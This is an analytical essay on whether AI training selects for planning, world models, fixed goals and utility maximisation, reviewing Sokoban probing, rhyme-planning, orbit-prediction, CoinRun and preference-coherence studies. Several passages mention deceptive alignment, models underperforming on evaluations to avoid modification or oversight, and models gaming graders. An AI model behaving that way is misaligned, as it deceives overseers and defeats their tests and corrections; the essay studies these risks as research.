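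When different motivations would earn the same reward, something else has to determine which one an AI develops. Pretraining makes some motivations more likely from the start, and training may favour those that are simpler or need less computation. The behaviour that training selects for is therefore a much better guide to what an AI will do on tasks like those in training than to what it will do elsewhere.

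In evolution, an animal's offspring may inherit genes that did nothing to help it reproduce, whereas a gradient step acts on the parts of a network that affected the rewarded behaviour. If the deceptive AI writes good software to further its long-term goal, training might strengthen both the goal and the plan for achieving it. Or it might strengthen a direct tendency to write good software, and the goal would gradually lose its influence. Which happens depends on the network and the training method as well as the reward.

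### Whether any training selects for maximisers

In 2022 one critic of step 6 went further and claimed nobody knows of a training method that selects for expected-utility maximisers. Humans, evolution's most capable products, aren't maximisers. Reinforcement learning seemed to produce motivations that depend on context, so a trained agent would lack the fixed ranking of all outcomes that a utility function needs. The most capable AI systems of the time were not even agents.

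That last premise is out of date. In 2022 the leading systems were language models that mostly continued text or answered questions. By 2025 and 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to train them to carry out long tasks, in which they use tools, check results and change their approach.

Some of the conditions that favoured heuristics in 2019 have also changed. Hubinger and colleagues observed that developers used vastly more computation to train a network than to run it, which favoured heuristics worked out in advance. They also considered memory that lasts from one episode to the next completely hypothetical. Models that write out long chains of reasoning now do much more computation when they run, and the text they write serves as a memory. Current agents can also keep notes in files, and training tasks are more varied. These changes should increase the pressure towards learning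 during a task and towards planning.

An agent can plan well even if its priorities change with the wording of a request, so such inconsistency doesn't overturn the claim that training selects for agency and intelligence. Training won't correct the inconsistency if it rarely affects reward. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so finding one that fits the agent's behaviour doesn't show that its priorities are consistent. Ortega and colleagues' ideal agent does maximise expected reward, but only on the tasks it trained on, and only if training reaches the optimum.

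Defenders of expected utility often reply that they use it as shorthand for choosing actions by their consequences, partly because there is no good mathematical theory of anything weaker. The critic could accept this, having argued that the dangers of goal-directed AI don't depend on its being a maximiser. But the shorthand leaves out a testable difference between goal-directed systems and maximisers. A goal-directed system can be very good at achieving its goals while breaking rules that a maximiser has to follow, for example by preferring a coin toss to either of its outcomes or by ranking the same outcomes differently in different contexts.

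## What experiments find inside trained neural networks

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, so they can test it for plans and world models more directly than they can test a rat. Success at difficult tasks isn't enough to show that a network has either, because networks that work in other ways could also succeed.

The AI evaluation organisation METR uses time horizons to measure how well models complete long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. The current estimates in METR's *Task-Completion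 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from over a hundred software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, but AI capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

An agent's horizon can lengthen because it makes fewer errors, without any change in how it works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If an agent works in one-minute steps, any error ruins the task, and it makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes 69-minute tasks half the time. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles its horizon to 138 minutes, whether it plans or acts from habit.

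### Plans in a puzzle game

The clearest evidence that training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

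They guessed that the network might store a plan as a set of notes about individual squares, such as "the next box on this square will go left". To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off a given square, if at all. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to work out the answers itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the network's activity must have contained information about its future moves.

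The researchers could watch plans form by reading the probes at successive moments. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first laid out a short route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. They added the activity pattern for "never" at squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

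| Layer altered | Agent walked the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushed the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the stored plans guide the agent's moves, though the effect on boxes in the first layer is fairly modest. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples of the network abandoning a bad route.

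*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of the same type makes its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each laid out like the board. The researchers found paths in 59 of them. For example, a channel for "right" is active at the squares from which a box will move right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by about 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by about 11%, compared with about 41% for a random 37 of the path channels.

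The connections between channels extend a path one square at a time in the direction of movement, so they contain part of a model of what each move does. Obstacles contribute negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, and another path can then form. This network uses its model to choose actions. The recovery test of Richens and colleagues couldn't show that the agents it covered did so.

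The Sokoban results support step 4 in a way that language models can't, because the network learned to plan without any human text to imitate. However, the network's design made this easier. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it repeats its calculations several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The model that Taufeeque and colleagues found covers only movement on a Sokoban board.

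### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the second line and then looking for a rhyme, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model with a more interpretable network, whose activity divides into features that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed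 the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some plans. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their examples as successes. The study therefore shows that one language model sometimes plans a few words ahead, but not how often models do this.

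Later studies of open models, whose weights anyone can inspect, differ on how common this planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference at a single point near the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in the model's next line and the words leading up to it. A line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became one that ended "bathed in a golden light". They conclude that such planning is universal in these models and begins at 1 billion parameters.

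*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first choose "an". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and did worse when the researchers removed its features for the planned word.

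Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen altered features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models did little to prepare for the rhyme they had represented in advance, since the altered second lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original ones had.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) suggest why different methods give different answers. In the largest models of three families, they could decode the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that rhymed differently. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases. It had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models contained the information but kept relying on the last word of the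 first line.

Altering the activity at that last word is rather like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, so it would also affect a model that improvised its second line and looked back for the rhyme only at the end. Maar and colleagues guard against this by removing the first line and the final word of the second, then checking whether the model still produces the right rhyme from the words that remain. All their models did so more often than chance. But the last few of those words could be enough, as "in the" makes "night" more likely, so the test doesn't show that a model planned the whole line.

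Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes up capacity that a small model can use better elsewhere. They also point out that a model learning to predict text is always given the correct earlier words. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an", and the model can still predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may favour planning more strongly, but their experiments don't test this.

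### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can predict extremely well without learning the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the planets' positions, it predicted where they would be next. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

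The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave it some further training on forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

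A planet in a circular orbit illustrates how good predictions are possible without this law. If the planet moves 30 degrees around its star at every step, then, measuring positions from the star,

next position = 1.732 × current position − previous position

The rule is as accurate as its multiplier, and it contains no masses or forces. A different speed requires a different multiplier, which a network can work out from three earlier positions. Ellipses need a more complicated rule, and Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. However, a rule for continuing curves doesn't help predict what would happen if a second star passed by.

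The test of forces may be slightly unfair. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network may have had no way to infer the mass, which it needed to predict the force. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. A network that had the right law and lacked only the masses should still have predicted weaker forces farther from the star.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained several types of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then trained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places, but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks also tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. This is consistent with the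 theorems about competent agents, which show only that an agent must have the information its tasks test.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a network learns about orbits also depends on its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many recent positions the network could see, and used probes to look for forces and the dimensions of an ellipse.

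| Positions the network could see | How well probes read the force (*R*²) | How well probes read the ellipse (*R*²) | Accuracy of long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Lower |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Higher |

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but enough to calculate the next position from the force. With 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse instead, and its predictions were better because errors in single positions mattered less. So developers who select networks for accurate predictions will favour the one that fits curves over the one that represents forces.

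Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with forces would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't test this. They simplified the problem by giving every star the same gravitational strength. They also only read the forces with probes, without altering them as Bush and colleagues altered plans, so they can't be sure that the network uses them in its calculations.

These experiments narrow the claim that selection favours a world model, because training gave each network roughly as much of a model as its task needed. The Sokoban network had to predict what its pushes would do, and it acquired a model of them. The orbit network never acted on a planet, and its original training did not require it to predict what would happen if the forces changed.

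### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave an agent's goal as underdetermined as its model of the world. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but often missed the coin.

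Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but the goal its designers intended doesn't. As long as the coin was at the end, getting it and reaching the end earned the same reward, so training couldn't favour either goal.

The result doesn't show that the agent had the goal of reaching the end, because it may have learned only the habits of moving right and avoiding danger. An experimenter could test this by putting the end of the level on the left, or by blocking the usual way and leaving a detour open. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should find its way there, while one with only habits should keep running to the right. The distinction matters for step 5 of the argument, which is about goals, though it hardly affects predictions of what happens when the coin moves.

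A little variety in training solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and then trained an agent on levels in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%. This agent then found coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent of a different design kept learning in the changed levels and came to pursue the coin, although it received no information about reward there.

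The first solution works if developers know which coincidence to break, as they did in CoinRun, where they had created it themselves. Realistic training tasks contain some obvious coincidences, such as the one between software working and passing its tests, and many others that nobody has thought to break. The models described earlier that tried to satisfy the grader may have learned to do so from such a coincidence, because the grader usually rewarded what the developers wanted.

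A wrong objective can also be harder to detect in a more capable system. A CoinRun agent visibly runs past the coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still seem helpful, as in deceptive alignment. It cites research in which models behaved deceptively or underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a system can recognise a test, such as moving the coin, the result may show only how it behaves when tested.

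### Consistent answers and consistent choices

Step 6 requires a system to rank outcomes consistently, which it can do even if it pursues unintended goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests the consistency of language models by asking them to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checking whether a single utility function fits their answers. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It also tests whether models value gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would, with a coin toss between two outcomes valued exactly halfway between them.

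We would expect this trend if training made models more like maximisers, but better reading could also produce it. Suppose a weak model and a strong one have the same fixed ranking of outcomes, but the weak model misreads 20% of the questions and gives the opposite answer, while the strong model does this for only 2%. If we ask about all three pairs in a set of three outcomes, the weak model's answers will form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) 16% of the time, and the strong model's about 2% of the time. Random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time. The strong model would look much more coherent even though both models have the same values.

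Critics also object that language models' answers depend on how a question is worded. If a model chooses whichever option comes first 90% of the time, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between the options, when it strongly prefers the first position. And if one wording leads a model to rank three outcomes as A, B, C, and another leads it to rank them as C, B, A, each set of answers is coherent. An experiment that used only one wording would yield a utility function, but no single ranking fits both sets of answers. A convincing test therefore has to present the same outcomes in several ways and fit one utility function to all the answers.

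A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so even if its answers passed this test, it could be describing a consistent set of values that has little influence on what it does.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring behaviour. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. This differs from success, because a model can use its capabilities fully and still be too weak to succeed, or be strong enough to succeed without using them fully. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four kinds of task that require several capabilities at once, and found that most models weren't fully goal-directed.

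Suppose a model can look up a single price correctly 95% of the time, and someone asks it for a list of ten prices. If it uses the same ability on each price, and its errors are independent, it should get the whole list right about 60% of the time. If it manages only 30% because it guesses some of the prices, it isn't using all its ability towards the goal. (The comparison is fair only if a long list doesn't make each price harder to look up.)

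A shortfall like this would be evidence against the simple view that training produces a maximiser of whatever goal the user states. It wouldn't prove that the model has no utility function, since the model might put some value on finishing quickly. The same model could also rank outcomes in a questionnaire with complete consistency, so neither test can replace the other.
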